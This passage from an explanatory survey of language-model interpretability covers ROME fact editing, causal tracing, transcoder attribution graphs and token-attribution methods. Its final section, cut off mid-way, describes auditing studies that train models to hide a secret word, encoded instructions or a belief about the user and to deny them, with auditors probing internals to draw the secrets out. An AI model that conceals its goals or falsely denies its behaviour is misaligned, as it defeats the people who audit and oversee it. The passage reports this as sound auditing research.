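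This view suggests a way to change a fact, which they called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, they first find the activation pattern $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging over texts that end with its name. They then use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what else it predicts about the subject. Finally they alter the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

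$$W_{\text{out}}'=W_{\text{out}}+\frac{C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\left(v_*-k_*W_{\text{out}}\right)}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Another subject with activation pattern $k$ receives only a fraction of the same correction:

$$\frac{kC^{-1}k_*^{\top}}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and should be near zero for most other subjects. If the fraction were 0.1 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit would move its output a tenth as much as the Space Needle's.

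On a standard set of 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after an edit with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence that the layer is a memory. Better evidence comes from CounterFact, a harder set of false statements that Meng and colleagues wrote. On CounterFact, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions and did not affect other subjects, while each competing method achieved only one of these results.

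### Edits that work in the wrong layers

Researchers had used the tracing results to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was a good guide by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and editing each fact at nine layers. If a fact is stored in the layer where tracing locates it, editing that layer should work best.

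The tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still changed them.

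In this experiment, edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the right answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

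The residual stream may explain this. An edit can work without replacing the stored fact, by adding a vector strong enough to outweigh it. Any layer can do this as long as later attention heads carry the vector to the end of the prompt. No heads come after the last layer, which would explain why edits fail there. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that it supplied the original one. ROME's mathematics also doesn't depend on the Transformer, because any matrix can serve as the memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to several matrices in Mamba, a language model without attention.

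### Different results for different model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers had a large effect.

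A second test, which Choe and colleagues called severing, gave a different result. They restored the residual stream but kept one module's output at its noised value. If that module is important, severing it should remove much of the benefit of restoring the stream. They severed each module at the layer where its effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Benefit lost by severing attention | Benefit lost by severing the feed-forward layer |
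|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers matter most in every model tested. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. In a third test, they therefore set a module's output at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs substantially lowered this count in Qwen and its DeepSeek relative, but not in GPT-2 XL or Llama 3.2 1B.

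Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through feed-forward layers, but their results better fit the weaker claim that Qwen needs both. Severing Qwen's feed-forward layer removed 84% of the benefit, and in the larger Qwen models, restoring either module helped. The difference between the model families persisted with single-token subjects, which suggests that early attention does more than join the pieces of a name so that the feed-forward layers can recognise it.

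Models within a family also differ. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the third test, and GPT-2 Large showed a clear attention effect in the first. Head count, feed-forward width, attention type and vocabulary size all failed to explain the pattern. DeepSeek's distilled models mostly behaved like the Qwen or Llama models they started from, which suggests that the cause is in the original model, not the later training. A researcher can't assume that a fact's location in one model family carries over to another.

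### Why single neurons are hard to read

Tracing and editing treat a feed-forward layer as a block. Interpreting its neurons individually is difficult because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three topics. Basketball activates the first neuron, jazz activates the second, and Texas activates both. The model can tell the topics apart by which neurons are active, as long as texts rarely mention basketball and jazz together. But an annotator who studies the first neuron will find texts about both basketball and Texas, and no neuron stands for Texas alone. Removing the first neuron to suppress basketball would also damage the model's handling of Texas.

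In a real layer, a topic can involve many neurons, each of which takes part in many topics. This overlap could explain the 3.6 patterns per neuron in the 2020 study. It is also why Sawant and Krejčí, writing in 2026, still describe feed-forward layers as black boxes within the Transformer.

### Replacing the layer with sparse features

A transcoder is a separate network trained to produce the same output as a feed-forward layer from the same input. It has far more units than the layer, called features, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one token. With enough features, concepts such as basketball, jazz and Texas can each have their own. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs a single vector and does not replace the layer's computation.

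Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. If $x^l$ is the residual stream vector at layer $l$, the feature activations $\alpha^l$ and the imitated feed-forward output $\hat{y}^l$ are:

$$\alpha^l=\text{JumpReLU}\left(x^lW_{\text{enc}}^l\right),\qquad \hat{y}^l=\sum_{l'\le l}\alpha^{l'}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}$$

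JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Letting each feature write to several layers reduces the number of features needed, because models often repeat the same step across layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features representing Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in the first layer.

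The replacement also makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. Normally a feed-forward layer's non-linear function stands between them, so the effect of an early feature depends on everything else that reaches the same neurons. The transcoder takes over that step. What remains between two features is the residual stream, which only adds, and attention and normalisation, which Ameisen and colleagues make linear by holding the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values from the run under study. The input $h_t$ to a feature $t$ is then a plain sum over earlier features and other sources $s$:

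$$h_t=\sum_s \alpha_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 2, and a head gives "Dallas" 0.4 of the last token's attention. After passing through the head's output-value matrix, the feature's output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the input vector of a "say Austin" feature at the last token. The effect through this head is 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. Doubling the "Texas" activation would double the calculated effect to 2.4, but in the real model it could also change the attention weight or the normalisation scale, so the actual effect might not double.

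### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the predicted word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

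In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated California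 features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state, because the new answer followed from a feature that represents neither city. Negative activations are unnatural, though, since the transcoder's features never go below zero in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use stronger injections for features that represented places other than US states.

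Ameisen and colleagues used the same method to study how a small 18-layer model stores a fact. Tracing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found no single "Jordan plays basketball" entry. One feature in the first layer detected the name. It contributed to basketball features, as did features for other celebrities and some that also responded to unrelated words. A separate path from "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general. This fits the earlier finding that a layer's output is usually a compromise among many neurons.

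### How closely the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all of the small model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the modified model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text. Reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

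To build an attribution graph for a prompt, researchers add the part of each output that the replacement misses back in as an error term. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The error terms have no inputs, so a path that leads to one can't be traced back any further.

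Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit when features explain only some of a node's inputs, while the replacement score counts only paths with no error terms. On an example about a telephone, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for single-layer transcoders. The main benefit of the cross-layer design was therefore that fewer paths were interrupted by error terms.

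A more direct test is to change features in both the replacement model and the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with every further layer, so a short step in a graph is more reliable than a long chain. The replacement model matched the directions of the changes better than their sizes, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause.

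The cross-layer design can also hide steps that the model really takes. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer version has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen each other across several layers. If the model works this way too, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

Researchers disagree about how much sparse features improve on neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, in which language models judged how interpretable each unit was, both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons, even when only strong activations were counted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims only a small gap for sparse autoencoders, a related method. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues also lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining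 from a different random seed can produce different features. Transcoders learn in much the same way, so they may share these faults, and a feature's label may then reflect the training run as much as the model.

### Labour, and the attention that stays fixed

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model, while reading the graphs takes work for every prompt. A graph can have millions of connections, and even after automatic pruning it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 features and other nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score only to 0.87.

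People then label the features and sort them into groups such as "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough, and they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. Others can now try their own prompts using a library that builds these graphs for popular open models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has published replications by researchers from several organisations.

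The method fails on some prompts because it freezes the attention weights, as in the earlier "Aunt Sally" example. In the acronym example, the small model had to continue "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly directed attention to the other words, an effect the graph leaves out.

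Their interventions have the same limitation, because they kept the original attention weights while changing the features. If suppressing "National" would have made a head attend elsewhere, the test couldn't have detected it. Kamath and colleagues developed their feature-pair method to address this limitation.

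## Tracing an answer back to its input tokens

Reading an attribution graph takes a lot of work, and often researchers only want to know which words in the prompt led to an answer. Token attribution scores each input token by its influence on the output. General methods such as occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients produce these scores, as do several methods that use the parts of a Transformer, so researchers can compare the two kinds on the same models and texts.

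### Weighting attention by its gradient

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same explanation for every possible answer. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf made the explanation specific to a chosen answer. They gave each attention weight a relevance score, multiplied that score by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and averaged over the heads. They then combined the layers as rollout does.

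Their later, simpler method uses the attention weight itself in place of the relevance score. In the notation of Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, slightly adapted, the matrix for layer $l$ with $H$ heads is:

$$\bar{A}^l=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\max\left(0,\,\nabla A^{l,h}\right)\odot A^{l,h}$$

The gradient depends on the value vectors, which rollout does not use. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to a head's output. The gradient with respect to the attention weight for token $j$ is then the dot product of $g$ with that token's transformed value. In the earlier example, a head gave 0.7 of its attention to "The", 0.2 to "France" and 0.1 to "capital", with transformed values of (0.1, 0), (0, 2) and (−3, 0). If $g$ is (0.5, 1), the gradients are 0.05, 2 and −1.5. Multiplying each gradient by its attention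 weight gives 0.035 for "The", 0.4 for "France" and −0.15 for "capital".

The method then sets the score for "capital" to zero, so a reader can't tell a token that counted against the answer from one that had no effect. Cui and colleagues tried keeping the negative gradients in image classifiers. The heat maps separated evidence for the chosen animal from evidence against it in pictures with two kinds of animal, but no longer covered the animal properly in pictures with only one kind. These results don't establish whether to keep negative gradients for text.

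### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the answer's logit. It divides the logit among the inputs of the last operation, then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, and so on back to the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP's main principle as conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit.

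In a linear layer, each input $x_i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it added to each output $z_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose one input adds 6 to an output and another adds −2, so the output is 4. If the output has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. But if the inputs add 101 and −100, they nearly cancel, and the inputs receive 101 and −100 from an output with a relevance of only 1. Chefer and colleagues had this problem where the residual stream adds two vectors, and they rescaled the relevance scores to keep them from growing.

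LRP was designed for image classifiers, and researchers adapted it to Transformers in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads but did not continue to the input. Some later versions used LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward layers.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for three operations that the standard ones didn't fit. The first is softmax. Even if all its inputs are zero, softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, so part of its output comes from no input. Their rule lets this part absorb some of the relevance. If $s_i$ is the attention weight, $x_i$ the score it came from, and $R^{\text{out}}$ the relevance of the weights, then:

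$$R_i=x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_jR_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a head's scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The rule assigns 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first score and nothing to the second, and the remaining 0.76 is absorbed. With scores of 10 and 0, the first score would receive less than 0.001. The rule therefore has the same saturation problem as a gradient. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the queries and keys that produced that weight receive almost no relevance.

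The second operation is the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so the Shapley value gives each factor half the credit. The attention weights' half goes back through softmax to the queries and keys. This lets AttnLRP credit a word for directing a head's attention even if the head copies nothing from that word. An earlier version, CP-LRP, stops at softmax and so treats the attention weights as fixed, as attribution graphs do.

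Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance through normalisation unchanged. This treats the scale $\sigma$ as fixed, as direct logit attribution does. A more literal linear approximation would leave about 99% of the relevance unassigned, because making a vector longer barely changes its normalised version. They take their good test results as evidence that the simplification works.

Software can apply all these rules in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to explain forecasts. The same pass also gives each neuron a relevance score. For example, when the small language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly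 activated one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

Relevance propagation may not need to be Transformer-specific. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a form of LRP that follows the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients, and presents it as model-agnostic. With such a tool, a researcher needs a rule for softmax but doesn't need to know that the softmax belongs to an attention head.

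### How AttnLRP compared with gradients and SHAP

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing tokens with a neutral baseline, starting with the most relevant, and recording how the model's confidence changed. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two confidence curves. It is high if replacing the top tokens lowers confidence much more than replacing the bottom ones, and about zero for a random ranking.

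The evaluation also used SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset in which people have marked the answer in the text. Accuracy on this dataset is the share of questions for which the top-ranked token lies inside the marked answer. This tests plausibility, since a model may also rely on words outside the marked answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD accuracy |
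|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Attention times gradient (Chefer) | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP did best in all three columns, but using the Transformer's structure doesn't guarantee a good result. Rollout also uses it and did worse than a random ranking on Llama 2, possibly because it drifts towards early tokens. Chefer's method multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but weighting them by gradients made it more than twice as good as integrated gradients on Wikipedia.

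Achtibat and colleagues left SHAP out of the language-model tests because it would have taken too much compute, but they ran it on an image Transformer. It scored 4.71 there, higher than integrated gradients (1.54), Chefer's method (2.60) and the standard form of CP-LRP (2.53). AttnLRP reached 6.19 with an additional rule that reduces noise in image models, and the same rule raised CP-LRP to 6.06. SHAP beat two methods tailored to Transformers in the one comparison that included it, so the Llama 2 results, which show that AttnLRP beats gradients, don't establish that it also beats SHAP.

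Which method does better also depends on the measure. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect. On Mixtral, it overlapped better with the marked answers than AttnLRP did (0.83 against 0.72), but its top-ranked token was right less often (0.86 against 0.96). On Wikipedia text, AtMan scored only 3.31, far below AttnLRP. A method that finds a short answer in a passage may thus be much less useful for explaining ordinary next-token predictions.

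### Keeping one vector for each source token

ALTI and GlobEnc turn each token's contribution into a single number at every layer, and rollout then combines these numbers. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, objected that this discards the direction of each contribution. Their method keeps the vectors. At every layer $l$, it splits the representation at position $i$ into one part for each input token $k$:

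$$x_i^l=\sum_kx_{i\leftarrow k}^l$$

DecompX treats the vector at each position as a sum of parts, each belonging to one input token. At the start, the only part is that position's own embedding. DecompX holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed, which makes attention linear, so each part can go through it separately and the results still add up to the real vector. After the last layer, the parts go through the model's classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each possible label. The bias vectors that BERT adds belong to no token, so DecompX divides them among the parts according to how strongly each part aligns with them.

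The feed-forward layer's non-linear function is harder to split among tokens. DecompX replaces the function at each neuron with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. Suppose one token adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −1, so the input is 2. If the function leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the output is also 2, and the tokens receive 3 and −1. If the second token adds −4 instead, the input is −1, the output is 0, and both tokens receive 0. Without the second token, however, the output would have been 3. DecompX divides only the actual output among the tokens, so it can miss that one token suppressed the neuron. Occlusion would detect this effect.

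Modarressi and colleagues report that in tests on encoders, DecompX consistently beat gradient methods, ALTI and other vector-based methods. They left out LIME and SHAP, citing earlier evidence that these were inefficient and unreliable.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, brought the same idea to decoders and divided the feed-forward output differently. If token $m$ adds $a_m$ to a neuron's input, its share of that neuron's output is:

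$$\alpha_m=\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The shares are always positive and add up to 1, which avoids scores far larger than the output. For inputs of 3 and −1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02. However, a token that added nothing to the neuron still gets a share, since $e^0=1$. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens where one token adds 3 and the others add 0, the token that activated the neuron gets only 2% of the credit. Hong and colleagues ran their token-ranking tests on prompts of one or two sentences, where this dilution is much weaker. They also compared alternatives to softmax, so the formula isn't essential to the method.

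In these tests, Hong and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in factual statements and indirect-object sentences given to Llama 2 13B. Masking DePass's top tokens lowered the probability of the right answer substantially more than masking those chosen by integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP or attention-based rankings. When they kept only the top tokens, all methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. Huang and Chan had likewise found no clear winner on this kind of test. The main comparison in *DePass* doesn't include occlusion, DecompX or AttnLRP.

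In another experiment, Hong and colleagues tested whether attribution can find harmful parts of a prompt. They put false information before a question, trained a linear probe to recognise untruthful internal vectors, and used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to the probe's result. They compared this with TACS, an existing method that applies a probe directly to each token's vector, and masked the same number of tokens with both methods.

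| Model and dataset | Correct without false information | With false information | After TACS masking | After DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 90.0% | 65.6% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. A token's own vector can contain information from earlier tokens, so a probe applied to it may mask a word that merely follows the false statement. Tracing the contributions back to the input should avoid that mistake.

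### Learning which heads to rely on

Some heads' attention weights are better clues to a token's influence than others'. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore trained a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$, which can be a token or a whole sentence, by adding up the attention it received while the model wrote its answer:

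$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

AT2 learns its coefficients by blocking attention to a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. Training repeated this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted the effects as well as possible. Attributing a new answer then requires only a sum of the attention weights, weighted by the coefficients. AT2 can learn to ignore heads that mostly attend to irrelevant tokens, but it can't correct for differences in the value vectors within a head, because each head has only one coefficient.

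Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with a LIME-style linear model, fitted separately to 32 to 256 random ablations of each example. In one test, they removed the five highest-ranked sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. In the other, they removed random sets of sources and compared the actual effects with those predicted by the scores.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the two methods performed about equally well at finding which parts of a text the model had used for summaries and answers to questions. The result was similar for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where the sources included the model's written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of all heads' attention, which did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked about as well when trained on general instructions as on examples of the task at hand.

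The tie shows that AT2 can replace a slow model-agnostic method, but not that it is more faithful. AT2 is trained to predict the effects of ablations, so it has little room to beat a method that measures those effects directly for each example. In a practical test on HotpotQA, whose questions require two passages hidden among irrelevant ones, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved slightly more with AT2 than with the linear model based on 32 ablations, though the linear model's scores may have been noisy with so few ablations.

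In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) also trained a model on attention weights, but to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a text's label. For each word, the model, a small network called ExpNet, takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer: one in each direction between the word and the classification token, for each of the 12 heads. Mihaila used three tasks, which were judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and detecting hate speech, and trained ExpNet on two at a time and tested it on the third.

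| Method | Film reviews (F1) | Grammar (F1) | Hate speech (F1) | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 | 0.20 |
| Attention times gradient (Chefer) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 | 2.83 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 13.89 |

LIME tied with Chefer's method on film reviews, where the difference of 0.003 was well within the margin of error of about 0.03. On hate speech, LIME and SHAP did clearly worse than Chefer's method.

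ExpNet leads partly because it could choose how many words to mark, while every other method had to mark a fixed number per dataset. On film reviews, 28.5% of the words ExpNet marked were correct, compared with 40.8% for LIME, but ExpNet found 66% of the correct words and LIME found 30%. On the grammar task, the fixed number was 15 words, which covers nearly all of a typical sentence. Several methods therefore found every correct word, but only about a fifth of the words they marked were correct. On a ranking measure that doesn't depend on the number of words marked, ExpNet came first only on film reviews.

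These scores also measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and *ICE* found almost no correlation between the two. If BERT relied on an irrelevant word, ExpNet's training would teach it to leave that word out. The explanation would look more plausible, but readers would not see that BERT had relied on the word.

### What deletion tests reward

Mihaila defends using human judgement, arguing that the usual tests of faithfulness are flawed. Most of the results above come from deletion tests, which can favour methods that resemble those tests.

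Suppose a prompt reads "France is in Europe. The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. Deleting "capital" lowers this to 0.4, and deleting "of" lowers it to 0.8. Deleting either mention of "France" lowers it only to 0.85, because the other one remains, but deleting both lowers it to 0.05. Occlusion, which deletes one token at a time, ranks "capital" first, then "of", then the two mentions of "France". No method can beat occlusion on a test that removes only each method's top-ranked token, because the test repeats the measurement that produced occlusion's ranking. If the test removes the top two tokens, a method that gives both mentions of "France" high scores may do much better than occlusion.

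A method fitted to random ablations of many tokens at once can learn that the two mentions matter together, which gives it an advantage in tests that also remove many tokens, such as those that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. AttnLRP and DePass compute their scores without deleting tokens, so their good results on deletion tests are somewhat more convincing. But these tests still measure the effect of removing a token, whereas a decomposition divides up the original computation, in which the token was present. A decomposition can therefore be correct and still get a low score, as with the neuron that one token had switched off.

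Deletion tests also produce unnatural text, as occlusion does. Deleting "of" may lower the probability of "Paris" because "The capital France is" no longer reads like a sentence, even though "of" contains no information about the answer. Replacing the word with a blank token has a similar effect. Blocking attention to the word keeps the other tokens in their original positions, but the model didn't train with such gaps either.

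Removing tokens in both orders, as Achtibat and colleagues did, cancels some of this general damage, which affects both curves. Some remains if the top-ranked tokens are the ones that hold sentences together. Deleting whole passages, as in the HotpotQA experiment, is safer because the remaining text still reads normally.

Other tests of explanations can be misleading too. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) scored heat maps by how well they outlined objects in photographs. When the researchers deliberately added a step that made their heat maps noisier, the average precision rose from 11.6 to 13.2. The scoring software had set a threshold for separating object from background that happened to suit noisy maps. With a threshold 0.3 times as high, the noisy version scored 7.3 and the clean one 8.9.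 The ranking of the two versions therefore depended on a setting unrelated to the model being explained.

### The cost of explaining a 1,000-token prompt

The tailored methods have a clearer advantage in computation, though not all of them have it. The table shows how much computation is needed to score every token of a 1,000-token prompt for one answer.

| Method | Approximate computation |
|---|---|
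| Occlusion | 1,000 forward passes |
| Linear model fitted to ablations | 32 to 256 forward passes in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests |
| Integrated gradients | Tens of forward and backward passes |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass |
| Full decomposition | One decomposed pass, with 1,000 vectors at each position |
| AT2, after training | Less than half a forward pass |

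The number of passes SHAP and LIME need depends on how many altered texts one samples. In Mihaila's measurements on BERT, LIME took about eight seconds per text and relevance propagation about a third of a second. A backward pass normally requires storing the activations of every layer, which can be a problem for a large model. Storing only some activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but requires a second forward pass. Occlusion needs no such storage, and it can run on a model that a company offers only through an interface, as long as the interface returns probabilities.

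AT2 needs little compute per answer, but it must first be trained for each model, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a linear model to 32 ablations per answer reaches that total after 2,000 answers, and occlusion on 1,000-token prompts does so after 64 answers.

Full decomposition needs far more memory. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the ordinary vectors for 1,000 tokens take up 8 MB per layer at 16 bits per number. Splitting each vector into 1,000 parts gives about 4.1 billion numbers (1,000 × 1,000 × 4,096), which take up 8 GB. The causal mask in a decoder halves this. A program can discard each layer's parts once it has computed the next layer's, but a 10,000-token prompt would still need about 400 GB.

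Hong and colleagues describe the overhead of DePass as minimal because the calculations can all run in parallel. But each part has to pass through the value, output and feed-forward matrices separately, so the arithmetic also grows with the square of the prompt's length. A 1,000-token prompt takes roughly as much arithmetic as several hundred ordinary forward passes, which is comparable to occlusion. In return, decomposition gives researchers a vector for each token at every layer, which they can compare with any direction of interest, such as the one found by a truthfulness probe.

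The difference shrinks if sentence-level attribution is detailed enough for the purpose. With the same prompt divided into 20 sentences, occlusion takes 20 forward passes, and a decomposition needs about 160 MB per layer. Occlusion is then practical for most single questions, and its scores are easy to interpret.

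## Finding hidden behaviour from inside and from outside

Token attribution explains a given answer, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour may have no suspicious answer to start from. The model's ordinary answers can look harmless, and direct questions about the behaviour may produce false denials. Internal methods seem promising here because a model has to represent a secret in some form to act on it.

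Researchers can't check findings about real hidden behaviour against a known answer, so they train a model to have a known secret or quirk. They usually also train it not to admit this, then have auditors search for the secret with different tools. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They trained another to follow instructions encoded in Base64, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing them, and a third to answer as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it knew.

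The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and then guessed the secret. For the internal methods, it also received the top words from the logit lens or the most informative features from a sparse autoencoder, both taken from a middle layer. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $f$ by its average activation $\bar a_f$ in the exchange and by the share $d_f$ of ordinary text on which it is active:

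$$\text{score}(f)=\bar a_f\,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

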